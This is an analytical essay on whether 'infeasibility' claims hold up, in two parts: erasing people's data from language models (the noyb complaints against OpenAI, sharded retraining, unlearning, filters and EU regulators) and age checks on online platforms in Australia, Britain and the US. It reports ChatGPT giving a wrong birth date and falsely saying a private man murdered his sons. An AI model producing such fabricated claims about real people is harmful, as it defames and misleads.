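Removing a person from a language model that has already learned from text about them is much harder than leaving a photographer's name out of a provenance record before publishing the file. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI refused, and on 29 April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on his behalf. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

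According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI told a man that it could not correct the date of birth ChatGPT gave for him. It said it could block prompts containing his name, but that this would block all information about him, not just the date. OpenAI was answering one person rather than arguing about a bill, but its answers became infeasibility claims once a regulator had to decide whether the company was complying with the GDPR.

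The claim about blocking is easier to doubt. A filter that checks ChatGPT's answers could let through a description of Schrems's career and withhold only a sentence that gives his date of birth, though it would miss some indirect answers, such as his age in a particular year. OpenAI may have been right that the filter it had in 2024 could not do this, but that is a much narrower claim than that no filter could.

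noyb accepted that OpenAI couldn't correct ChatGPT and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that nobody may use a system to generate data about individuals if the system can't produce accurate results. On this view, a company that pleads infeasibility is admitting that it breaks the law. But the GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, which is less than perfect accuracy, so the admission is only damaging if OpenAI left out a reasonable step.

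No regulator has ruled on this. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the dispute, and in June 2024 OpenAI answered Schrems's request for a copy of his data, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. A complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the case by January 2025, according to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing.

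In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man with no public role who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. These claims were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, which means training it further, so that it gives accurate results about him. Ireland's commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb listed the case as pending 20 months after filing.

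Deleting a saved answer is easy. The further training that noyb requested isn't deletion, because OpenAI would have to teach the model true facts about a private man or train it to answer that it doesn't know him. A newer version of ChatGPT searches the web and, as noyb acknowledged, might be less likely to repeat the story, which would help the man without removing anything from a model.

### Four things "delete" can mean

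A request to delete someone's data can mean four different things, and a company may be able to do some but not others.

| What the company does | What may remain | Effect on a false date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the person's records from the training dataset | Everything the existing model has learned | None until the company trains a new model |
| Removes the records' effect on the model's parameters | Guesses based on other people's data | Uncertain, because the model may guess again |
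| Suppresses certain outputs | The information in the parameters | Users stop seeing the date unless someone gets round the filter |
| Deletes the whole model | Copies and derived models that others hold | The model stops giving the date, along with everything else |

Removing records from a dataset is ordinary database work once the company has found them. Finding them can take effort when the dataset consists of scraped web pages and several people share a name. The French data protection authority (CNIL) suggests in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a developer could index the addresses of the pages it scraped and ask the person which pages concern them.

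A company can always delete a model that it runs on its own computers. It can argue that deletion is disproportionate, since everyone who uses the model would lose it because of one person's request, but it can't argue that deletion is infeasible.

In Schrems's case there may have been no record to delete. If a language model has seen little about someone's birthday, it may produce a date that appears nowhere in its training data. CNIL notes that such answers can come from correlations the model learned from other data. Removing the documents about Schrems could then make the model's answers about him less accurate, since it would have even less information about him. His complaint was about accuracy, and a person whose medical history appears in a model's answers needs a different remedy.

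### Retraining in parts

The surest way to remove a record's effect on a model's parameters is to delete the record and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, explains why no simpler method offers the same guarantee. Training spreads what a model learns across its parameters, so an engineer can't look up a single entry and erase it.

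A developer can reduce the work of retraining by dividing the data before training. In sharded training, also called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer divides the dataset at random into, say, ten parts, or shards, and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, software combines the ten models' answers, for instance by taking a vote. If a customer whose data is in one record asks for deletion, the developer deletes the record and retrains only the model that was trained on it. This takes a tenth of the work of full retraining, and the guarantee is just as strong, because the other nine models were never trained on the record.

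The developer can reduce retraining further by training each model in stages and keeping a copy after every stage. If the record was added in the fourth of five equal stages, the developer goes back to the copy from the third stage and repeats only the last two. A record is equally likely to be in any of the five stages, so on average the developer repeats three of them.

These savings shrink as requests accumulate. One random request has a 0.9 probability of missing any given shard, so the probability that ten requests all miss it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average, ten requests therefore affect 10 × (1 − 0.35), or about 6.5, of the ten shards. Handling them together still takes less work than retraining one shard ten times, but the developer has to repeat about two thirds of the original training.

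By the same arithmetic, sharding works poorly for well-known people. Someone mentioned on 30 web pages, scattered at random, would appear in about 9.6 of the ten shards on average. Sorting the data by person would help a bank with one file per customer, but not a developer training on web pages that each mention dozens of people.

A vote works well when a model only has to choose between "cat" and "dog", but a sharded chatbot would have to run ten models for every token it writes, each trained on only a tenth of the text. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a developer can't add sharding afterwards to a model trained in the usual way, such as Llama 3 405B. For existing models, the claim of infeasibility is correct, though it depends on the developer's earlier choice to train without sharding. For future models, the developer would need to show that sharding costs too much or makes the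 model too weak.

Full retraining looks more practical when a company doesn't have to do it for each request. CNIL accepts periodic retraining that covers many requests at once, and points out that the GDPR normally allows one month to respond, plus two more for complex or numerous requests. A company that retrained every three months would do the same number of retrainings whether it received ten requests or ten thousand. This may suit a small model that sorts insurance claims, but Bogen and colleagues describe the cost of retraining the largest language models even once as often prohibitive.

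Developers also train new models for commercial reasons, and when they train one from scratch, leaving out someone's records adds little to the cost. But many developers update an existing model instead. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the rights to correction and erasure apply to machine learning, describes models that learn continually, where each version depends on the ones before it. Someone's data can then affect every later version, even if the developer deleted the original records years ago.

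### Unlearning by further training

Because retraining is expensive, many researchers try to change the finished model instead. In ordinary training, software shows the model a sentence such as "Anna Berg was born in May" and adjusts the parameters slightly to make "May" more probable after the preceding words. A simple way to unlearn the sentence is to make the opposite adjustment, so that "May" becomes less probable. The software usually alternates this with ordinary training on other text to keep the model from losing unrelated abilities.

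The probabilities of all possible next words must still add up to 1. If the adjustment lowers "May" from 0.60 to 0.02, the 0.58 it loses goes to other words, perhaps mostly to "June". This may be enough to protect a secret, but someone who complained about a false date might get another false date. To prevent this, the developer has to train the model to answer that it doesn't know. noyb had complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for Schrems instead of saying that it didn't know.

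Some methods of this kind come with a mathematical proof that the adjusted model is similar to a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues explain that nearly all such proofs apply to models that sort things into categories, and that they often guarantee only a high probability of success. Most methods for chatbots have no such proof. They make unwanted text less likely, which Bogen and colleagues consider closer to ordinary training for good behaviour than to removing anything.

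Unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. Grasshoff and colleagues report that performance may deteriorate exponentially as a developer removes more data, and that this may affect some groups of people more than others. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, so a developer could argue that erasing data would violate the Act. This argument is plausible for a medical model that has to forget thousands of patients, but much less so if it has to forget one patient among millions. In either case, the developer can measure the model's accuracy before and after the data is removed.

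If a user's prompt includes some of the information that a developer has removed, the model may also behave as if the rest had never been removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a woman whose records a developer has removed completely. A model trained on data about similar people may still correctly infer something about her health if a user types in her age and address.

An attacker who can question the model both before and after unlearning can also compare the answers to infer what the developer removed. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, researchers have reconstructed deleted training data in this way with high confidence. Even exact removal is vulnerable to such comparisons. The danger is probably greatest for open-weight models, since anyone may have kept the old version. A person who asks for deletion could therefore draw attention to the information they wanted to hide.

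### How to tell whether something is gone

Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions. Bogen and colleagues describe tests that use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks. Researchers give the model the same questions before and after applying the unlearning method. If every question has four options and the score falls from 70 to 25 per cent, the changed model is doing no better than guessing. But the information may still be in the model's parameters and come out in response to different questions.

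Even when a test is about one person, finding no leaks is weak evidence that the removal worked, though a single leak is enough to show that it failed. Suppose a model reveals someone's address in response to 3 per cent of the prompts that users might try. A tester who tries 100 of those prompts at random would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never seeing the address (0.97^100). An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, so the real risk may be higher than the test suggests.

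In a more direct test, the developer plants "canaries", which are random pairs of facts, in the training data and later checks whether the model reveals them. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how the developer designs the canaries and words the prompts. Only someone who controls the training can run the test, so a regulator or a later buyer of the model can't. The test also measures how much a model leaks in general, which may be of little use to the person who complained.

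Grasshoff and colleagues found that there is still no standard way to verify unlearning. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it can't prove that one person's data is gone, unless it retrained without the data or used a method like sharding. This lack of proof doesn't show that further training fails to protect people, but it gives regulators good reason to doubt a company that says it has deleted something by further training.

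### Removal and suppression are different goals

Bogen and colleagues mainly argue that a model may still produce data that has been removed from it, and that suppressing an output leaves the underlying data in the model. For example, a developer might delete every document containing a certain phone number and retrain from scratch. The new model would still learn the format of phone numbers from other examples, so it could generate the deleted one. That would be less likely than before, but no one could guarantee that it would never happen.

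The argument matters most for creative works, because a work is seldom in only one file. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator, can generate Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of the character were personal photographs. A developer could delete a novel from the training data and still have reviews, summaries and long quotations from other websites. Deleting all of those would remove much that the novelist has no right to control. Bogen and colleagues also imagine a developer trying to remove Spider-Man by deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, which might well work but would remove far more than Spider-Man from the model.

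In US copyright law, an output may infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to the original, and courts decide this case by case. Bogen and colleagues point out that no program can reliably apply this test, since a colour scheme may matter in one work and not in another. A developer would be right to call it infeasible to block every infringing picture of Spider-Man. It would have a weaker case for saying the same about stopping a chatbot from reproducing whole pages of a novel word for word, because software can compare an answer with a known text.

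Suppression may not be enough when a law requires removal, because the information stays in the parameters and someone who gets around the filter can still extract it. Users of an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may satisfy some laws, depending on their wording and on whether exposing the information takes unusual, hostile use.

Filters also have to recognise what they block. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man probably had to be trained on such pictures, so the company has kept the knowledge in another part of its system. A filter for people who have asked a company to forget them may likewise need a list of their names. CNIL advises developers to protect such lists carefully, because outsiders might infer who had objected from gaps in a chatbot's answers. It prefers general rules, under which software detects personal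 data in an answer and replaces it unless the system needs to give it. This approach is more selective than the block on Schrems's name that OpenAI described.

### What regulators have accepted

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had considered infeasibility a year before noyb's first complaint. On 11 April 2023 it set conditions for lifting its temporary restriction on ChatGPT, several of them due by 30 April, Freshfields reports. OpenAI had to let people, including those who didn't use the service, have false data about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was "technically unfeasible".

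This assumes that erasing a fact is easier than correcting it. In a language model, both mean changing the parameters, and erasure may not be any simpler. The Italian condition makes more sense if erasure includes suppressing outputs, since a company can hide a false date without knowing the true one. OpenAI told the Garante that it had introduced a way for people to have information they considered inaccurate erased, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. But noyb says OpenAI later refused to erase Schrems's date of birth. OpenAI's statement and its refusal are compatible only if, by erasure, it meant something like blocking all answers about a person.

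The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros over ChatGPT in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reports that the court decided only a question of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had followed the GDPR. The annulment therefore does not support the argument that compliance is infeasible.

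National authorities coordinate their work through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to its opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024), an authority can order a developer that has processed personal data unlawfully to erase the part of the dataset concerned. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model itself or both, provided the measure is proportionate. The authority may take into account "the technical and financial feasibility of the measure", along with the risks to people, the gravity of the violation and the amount of data.

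Feasibility thus matters in choosing a remedy, even though Article 17's basic duty to erase has no feasibility clause. But a developer takes a risk by claiming that partial deletion is impossible, because the EDPB's next step is harsher. An authority would be unlikely to order the destruction of ChatGPT over one wrong date of birth, but a developer that had trained a small model mostly on stolen medical files would have more to fear, and might be wiser to show that it could retrain.

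In guidance dated 5 January 2026, CNIL considers retraining the most effective response to individual requests. It allows filters, permanently or until the next training run, where retraining would be disproportionate. Whether a company must act depends on how sensitive the data is, what harm its disclosure could do, and how much the remedy would cost. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that informs users about public officials. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a man discovers that an insurer's model reveals the settlement of his claim, and the company must propose a solution.

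Juliussen and colleagues, cited by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 despite its cost, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. Whether cost can justify a refusal depends partly on why the person is entitled to erasure. CNIL is mainly concerned with people who object to otherwise lawful processing. In those cases, the GDPR lets a company weigh its own compelling reasons, which can include cost, against the objection before any duty to erase arises. If the company never had a lawful basis for using the data, there is no objection to weigh, and Juliussen and colleagues' reading is much stronger.

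CNIL says a company that relies on a filter must show that the filter is effective and robust, by which it means that nobody can circumvent it. Bogen and colleagues consider suppression necessarily imperfect, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite documented ways to get around such filters. Taken literally, CNIL's condition would rule out the alternative that CNIL recommends, much as a legal requirement for "permanent" watermarks would rule out every watermark. A regulator could test a filter properly if it specified which prompts the filter must withstand.

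Erasure from models is still a small part of what authorities do. In 2025, 32 of them looked into how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. None of the seven recurring problems in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) concerns trained models. One of the seven is deleting data from back-ups, because some organisations said they couldn't always change part of a copy without affecting the whole. The EDPB doesn't insist that they alter every back-up at once, but it expects them to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, if they restore the data. Developers could similarly record requests and apply them to the dataset before each new training run.

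### What a developer can still refuse

The developer of an existing large language model can truthfully claim that it can't find and remove every trace of one person's data without retraining the model. CNIL agrees that a developer can't currently identify everything a model has memorised about someone unless that person provides more information. Grasshoff and colleagues worry that companies could use this as a loophole to refuse every request by saying that they can't find anyone in their models. CNIL's advice limits the loophole somewhat, since it recommends that developers let people submit the prompts that reveal their data and that developers also have their own procedure for questioning the model.

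The claim gives OpenAI a reasonable defence against a demand to retrain its models because of Schrems's birthday. It is a weak defence against a demand to stop ChatGPT from giving any date for it, because a filter or further training could probably prevent that most of the time. OpenAI has even less excuse in the Norwegian case. CNIL gives false accusations of crime as an example of harm that weighs in favour of a request, and ChatGPT doesn't need to describe a man unknown to the public. Ireland's commission isn't bound by the French guidance and may see both cases differently.

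When a developer removes someone's data from a model, the data remains in models already derived from it. A business may download a model, train it on its own documents and pass it on to others, who change it again. Grasshoff and colleagues call the results "models in the dark" because the companies in the supply chain usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers. The original developer can publish a new version and require its customers by contract to switch, as CNIL recommends, but recalling every copy of an open-weight model is infeasible.

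CNIL also warns that if unlearning methods improve, developers will have to grant requests they can refuse today. A company that keeps no record of refused requests would not know whom to contact when that happens. CNIL doesn't require developers who can't identify the people in their training data to keep it just to answer requests, but a developer that has deleted its data can't retrain the model without one person's records.

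Deletion is easiest before training, when it only means removing a file from a dataset. The EDPB suggests that developers wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, and let people opt out during that time without giving a reason. It lists these as extra safeguards, not general duties. They would not have helped the Norwegian man much if ChatGPT invented most of the story about him, but they would let someone withdraw an old blog post or a leaked address before training.

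## Checking users' ages: error rates, privacy and changed official judgements

In August 2023, the Australian government declined to make pornography sites check their visitors' ages because it thought the technology was immature. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. British ministers and the US Supreme Court have also changed their positions. Public bodies have often claimed that age checks are infeasible, whereas companies made most of the similar claims about watermarks and deletion. When officials reverse such a judgement, the technology may have improved, or they may now accept less than they once demanded. Lower demands explain much of the change in Australia.

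### Documents, faces and behaviour

The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* divides age assurance into verification, estimation and inference. Verification relies on a document or a trusted record. A user might photograph a passport and take a selfie, so that software can read the date of birth and compare the two faces. Or a bank that knows a customer's date of birth can confirm that the customer is over 16. These checks accurately give the age of the person named in the record, but a child can use a parent's passport if there is no selfie or similar check.

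Age estimation does not require an identity document. A developer trains software on photographs of people of known age, and the software then estimates an age, such as 17.2, from a new face. Some products use hand movements instead.

Age inference uses information that a platform already has. A user who gets "happy 13th birthday" messages is probably 13, while someone who opened their account 17 years ago can't be 15 unless the account used to belong to someone else. It doesn't interrupt users, but the software needs time to observe new ones. In some cases it has needed months rather than weeks to flag a likely child with confidence, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from Australia's online safety regulator.

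eSafety advises platforms to combine methods in a "waterfall". A platform might use inference to find suspicious accounts, ask their owners for a face scan, and require a document or bank check only if the scan leaves doubt. Most adults would then never have to show a passport.

### What an error of three years does

Suppose a face scan's age estimates are right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, so the average error in either direction is about 2.4 years. A 15-year-old passes a threshold of 16 if the software overestimates their age by at least one year, which happens 37 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 19, the software has to overestimate by at least four years, which happens only 9 per cent of the time. But a 20-year-old then fails whenever the software underestimates their age by more than a year, which also happens 37 per cent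 of the time.

| True age | Passes a threshold of 16 | Passes a threshold of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9% | 1% |
| 15 | 37% | 9% |
| 16 | 50% | 16% |
| 20 | 91% | 63% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 98% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so somebody has to decide how many children to let in and how many people of legal age to inconvenience. If the minimum age is 16, a strict threshold hurts people who have just turned 16 the most. A threshold of 19 would wrongly turn away 84 per cent of them. They would then have to give up some time and privacy to show a document, or lose the account if they don't have one.

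Better software helps most when the threshold is well above the legal age. Halving the standard deviation to 1.5 years would reduce the share of 15-year-olds who pass a threshold of 19 from 9 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but 25 per cent would still pass a threshold of 16.

Errors also vary between groups. In May 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of six age-estimation algorithms. On a set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 evaluation. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. An average over all ages doesn't show how well software separates 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and products may have improved since. A regulator would need the error rates for teenagers, broken down by sex and ethnic background.

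Repeated attempts can defeat an otherwise reasonable age check. eSafety found that some Australian platforms allowed more than ten tries at the same check, though the recommended limit was five. If every try were independent, a 15-year-old with a 37 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through in five tries (1 − 0.63^5) and a 99 per cent chance in ten. Even with a threshold of 19, about 60 per cent would get through in ten tries. The real increase is smaller because tries with the same face aren't independent, and software that correctly classifies someone as a child once will probably do so again. But a child can make the tries less alike by changing the lighting, putting on make-up or frowning.

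### Australia's 2023 judgement and its 2025 trial

The 2023 decision followed a "roadmap" on age checks for pornography that eSafety gave the government in March. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Roadmap for Age Verification* (2023) set three requirements for age assurance: it had to work reliably "without circumvention", cover sites hosted in Australia and abroad, and protect the privacy and security of adults who chose to watch legal pornography. The government concluded that existing technologies "cannot yet meet all these requirements" and that it was too early to make them compulsory.

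The word "yet" made this a claim that the technology was not ready, which better products could refute. But the first requirement, read literally, was for a check that nobody could circumvent. No age check can meet that standard, just as no shop can stop adults from buying beer for teenagers. The second requirement depended on jurisdiction as much as technology, because a foreign site can refuse to install a check that works well.

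eSafety had recommended a pilot, and InnovationAus' *Online age verification* mentions digital tokens as one technology it might have covered. The government put off the decision until the industry had written new codes of practice on pornography. A pilot would have been a better response to the claim of immaturity than waiting, since it could have produced evidence about which of the three requirements was hard to meet.

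The government later funded a trial of more than 60 verification, estimation and inference technologies from 48 vendors, and the main report appeared in August 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concluded that Australia could check ages "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that no substantial technological limitation prevented this. It found no single method that suited every situation.

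These findings seem to contradict the government's judgement of two years earlier because the two documents addressed different questions. The trial tested whether products could do what their vendors claimed and meet the project's criteria. It didn't need to show that nobody could get around them, or that a pornography site in another country would install them. The social media law doesn't require either of these, only "reasonable steps". Products probably improved between 2023 and 2025, but an age check from 2023 might also have met that standard.

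The trial's results also came too late to inform the decision to legislate, because Parliament had already imposed the duty in the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024. The results did influence how eSafety told platforms to carry out that duty.

The trial's critics included John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA). He resigned from the trial's advisory board in mid-August 2025 over the preliminary findings published in June. EFA's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* describes those findings as too favourable to the technology and in places contradicted by the trial's own evidence. After reading the final report, EFA still called "private, efficient and effective" age assurance an aspiration rather than a result.

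The vendors' role is another reason for caution. Testing a company's claims is useful, but the company chooses those claims, and it has no reason to claim that its product can stop a determined 14-year-old who has help from an older sibling. The organisation that ran the trial certifies age-checking systems, so it also had some interest in finding that they work. This doesn't show that the measurements were wrong, but it does make the trial much better evidence that capable products exist than that they keep children out.

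The detailed results were also more qualified than the headlines. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*, which covers the final report, mentions difficulties with a threshold of 13. eSafety says the trial found facial estimation effective for people well below or above an age threshold, and that errors are more common close to 16. This is a serious limitation for a law aimed at 15-year-olds. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* had reported the June findings with the headline claim of "no demographic bias in tools", which is hard to reconcile with NIST's results for women.

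### Changed standards in Britain and the United States

Britain passed a law in 2017 that would have made commercial pornography sites check ages. After several delays, the government abandoned the scheme in October 2019 but said it would pursue the same aim through broader legislation on online harms, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that checks were infeasible. Under the later Online Safety Act, sites that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether Australia's 2023 decision held lessons for Britain, the government replied that the checks must ensure that children are not "normally able" to encounter pornography, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. That standard allows for some children getting through, which Australia's 2023 requirements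 did not.

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of the Communications Decency Act, partly because many people publishing online had no feasible way to check ages. The Act made it a crime to show minors indecent material online, but gave a defence to people who checked ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The Court relied on a lower court's findings that there was no effective way to check the ages of people using email, newsgroups or chat rooms, and that credit card checks would cost non-commercial sites too much. People who couldn't check ages couldn't use the defence, so the law would have silenced them.

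Congress tried again with a narrower law for commercial sites. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court kept that law on hold, mainly because the government hadn't shown that it would work better than filtering software that parents could install. Filters can block foreign websites, which an American age-check requirement may not reach, and some children could pass an age check with their own credit cards. But the justices also noted that the factual record was about five years old and that the internet changes quickly. They sent the case back for the lower court to update the facts, treating the finding of infeasibility as temporary more explicitly than courts usually do.

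In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority stressed how much the internet had changed since the earlier cases, but it also applied a more lenient legal test. In 2004 the government had to show that no less restrictive measure would be as effective, while in 2025 the law only had to serve an important interest without burdening adults' speech much more than necessary. Texas could therefore win without proving that age checks keep children away from pornography, or that they do so better than filters, and the decision doesn't establish either claim.

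### What happened after 10 December 2025

By mid-December 2025, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts that they identified as belonging to children under 16. By early March 2026, they had blocked more than 300,000 others. These figures came from the companies, which were legally required to answer eSafety's questions. The figures refute any claim that platforms can't find large numbers of under-age accounts.

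The figures are less informative about how many children lost access. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age* gives an estimate of 1.194 million young people affected, which would mean about four accounts each. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some accounts were inactive. A company that offers several services through one login may also have counted children who had never opened the restricted service.

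Surveys give a better idea of how many children remained. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers that the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the rule took effect and in March and April 2026. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. About 37 per cent of all the children had an account both times, 13 per cent had lost theirs, and 5 per cent had gained one.

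An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents found a larger fall, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. This may be partly because the surveys covered slightly different ages, but parents may also be unaware of some of their children's social media use. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent after the rule began. If some children hid their accounts because of the rule, a survey of parents would overstate the rule's effect.

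Use fell even less than account ownership, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The law restricts accounts, but people can watch many YouTube videos without one. In the later survey, 73.6 per cent of the children had used YouTube in the past four weeks, but only 23.3 per cent had their own account there. A flawless age check at sign-up would therefore leave much of this use unaffected. In June 2026 a study in the *British Medical Journal* found that 85 per cent of a group of young Australians still used restricted platforms. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) gives their ages as 12 to 17, but *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives them as 12 to 15. If the wider range is right, the figure includes teenagers who are allowed to have accounts.

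The rule was meant to do more than keep most children off social media within three months. When it began, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said it would "create normative change", according to eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age*. In one early sign of this, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. A rule that some children evade may still help a parent who wants to say no, if fewer of the child's friends have accounts. But two thirds of the children said the rule had had no effect on them.

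### Weak technology or unused technology

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children | Where the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | No check took place |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | The platform relied on a stated age |
| The check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | The technology made an error |
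| The child used make-up, someone else's ID or a similar trick | 12.0% | The child deceived the check |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | An adult got around the check |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | The platform did not stop a return |
| The child used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% | The platform did not recognise an Australian user |

Most of the failures happened before any estimate of age was made. StratNews Global's *Australia threatens court action against social media giants* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, answered the regulator's criticism by pointing out that the government's own trial had found "natural error margins" around the age of 16. Meta is right about the error margins, and they may explain the 18.2 per cent, but they can't explain why half the children had never faced a check.

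eSafety's compliance report describes other failures that have little to do with the accuracy of face scans. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had given the wrong age. The company wanted to avoid excluding people who had made a mistake, but 14- and 15-year-olds had nothing to lose by trying. Other platforms blocked a child who entered an honest date of birth for only a few hours, after which the child could try again with a false one. One parent who reported her child's account, in an example in the report, had to supply a lawyer's letter to prove that she was the mother.

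Some platforms did much better. A few didn't trust their own inference software, so they logged out all their Australian users and made them pass an outside company's age check before returning. Others used the age range that Apple's app store can supply for a device. A platform that says such measures are infeasible has to explain why its competitors managed them. Some platforms already had inference software and chose not to use it for this purpose. Communications Minister Anika Wells accused the companies of "choosing to do the absolute bare minimum" so that the law would fail, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. The unused software is consistent with her accusation but doesn't prove the motive.

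These surveys don't show that the technology would be good enough if everyone used it. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the research company Pureprofile in which only 31 per cent of children had ever faced a face scan, but close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. If platforms scanned every user and nearly half the children passed, children would get in mainly because of scanning errors, not because platforms had failed to check them. Platforms would then need to set a higher threshold and check the documents of users who fell below it, so many more people aged 16 or older would have to prove their age. The pass rate relies on children's own accounts and may include children who succeeded only after several tries, so it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

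The regulator also has an interest in blaming the platforms, since otherwise it may be enforcing an unworkable law. It did have Stanford University's Social Media Lab and other academics review the evaluation, and it published unflattering results, such as the small fall in use. But children may not know why a platform took no action on their account. A child who gave a false age years ago might say that the platform never asked, when inference software had checked the account and wrongly classified it as an adult's.

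Courts may eventually have to decide how much weight to give the error margins. A platform doesn't break the law just because some children still have accounts. eSafety has to prove that the platform failed to take reasonable steps, and this requirement works much like a feasibility clause because eSafety says that what is reasonable depends partly on "technological feasibility". When asked why nobody had yet paid a fine, the commissioner told senators that "we do not have a fine-issuing button", according to eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

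In June 2026 the government moved to let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million, and the commissioner could question current and former employees, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026). Wells said that month that she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Internal emails could show whether a company tried a stricter check and found that it failed, or never tried one.

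### Age prediction in chatbots

AI chatbots can infer age from conversations as well as account details. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users were under 18, using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user was active and the age the user had given. Users it identifies as minors get a more restricted version, and adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age. Mistaking an adult for a minor is therefore less serious than on a platform that shuts the account, so OpenAI can apply the restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age.

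A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well such a system works. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and the system recognises 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It would be right about 94.5 per cent of all users, but it would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. A system that assumed everyone was an adult would be 90 per cent accurate without protecting any minors. Judging a company's claim therefore requires separate error rates for minors and adults, and preferably a third for 16- and 17-year-olds, who write more like adults than 12-year-olds do.

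### Privacy objections and the token

A service may have to check adults to find the children among its users. This worries privacy groups, particularly for pornography sites, where a leak could connect people's names with what they watched. Digital Rights Watch's *Campaign win against age verification* (2023) welcomed the Australian government's decision that year and argued that age verification does more harm than good. The government had accepted in its response that every method then available had privacy and security problems.

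The best technical reply is a token that proves someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. An adult shows a passport once to a company that checks ages. The adult's phone picks a long random serial number, disguises it and sends it to the company, which signs it with a key that it uses only for people over 18. The phone then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. When the adult visits a site, the phone hands over the number and its signature. The site checks the signature and learns that the visitor is over 18, but not their name. The checking company has never seen the undisguised number, so it and the site can't match their records even if they share them.

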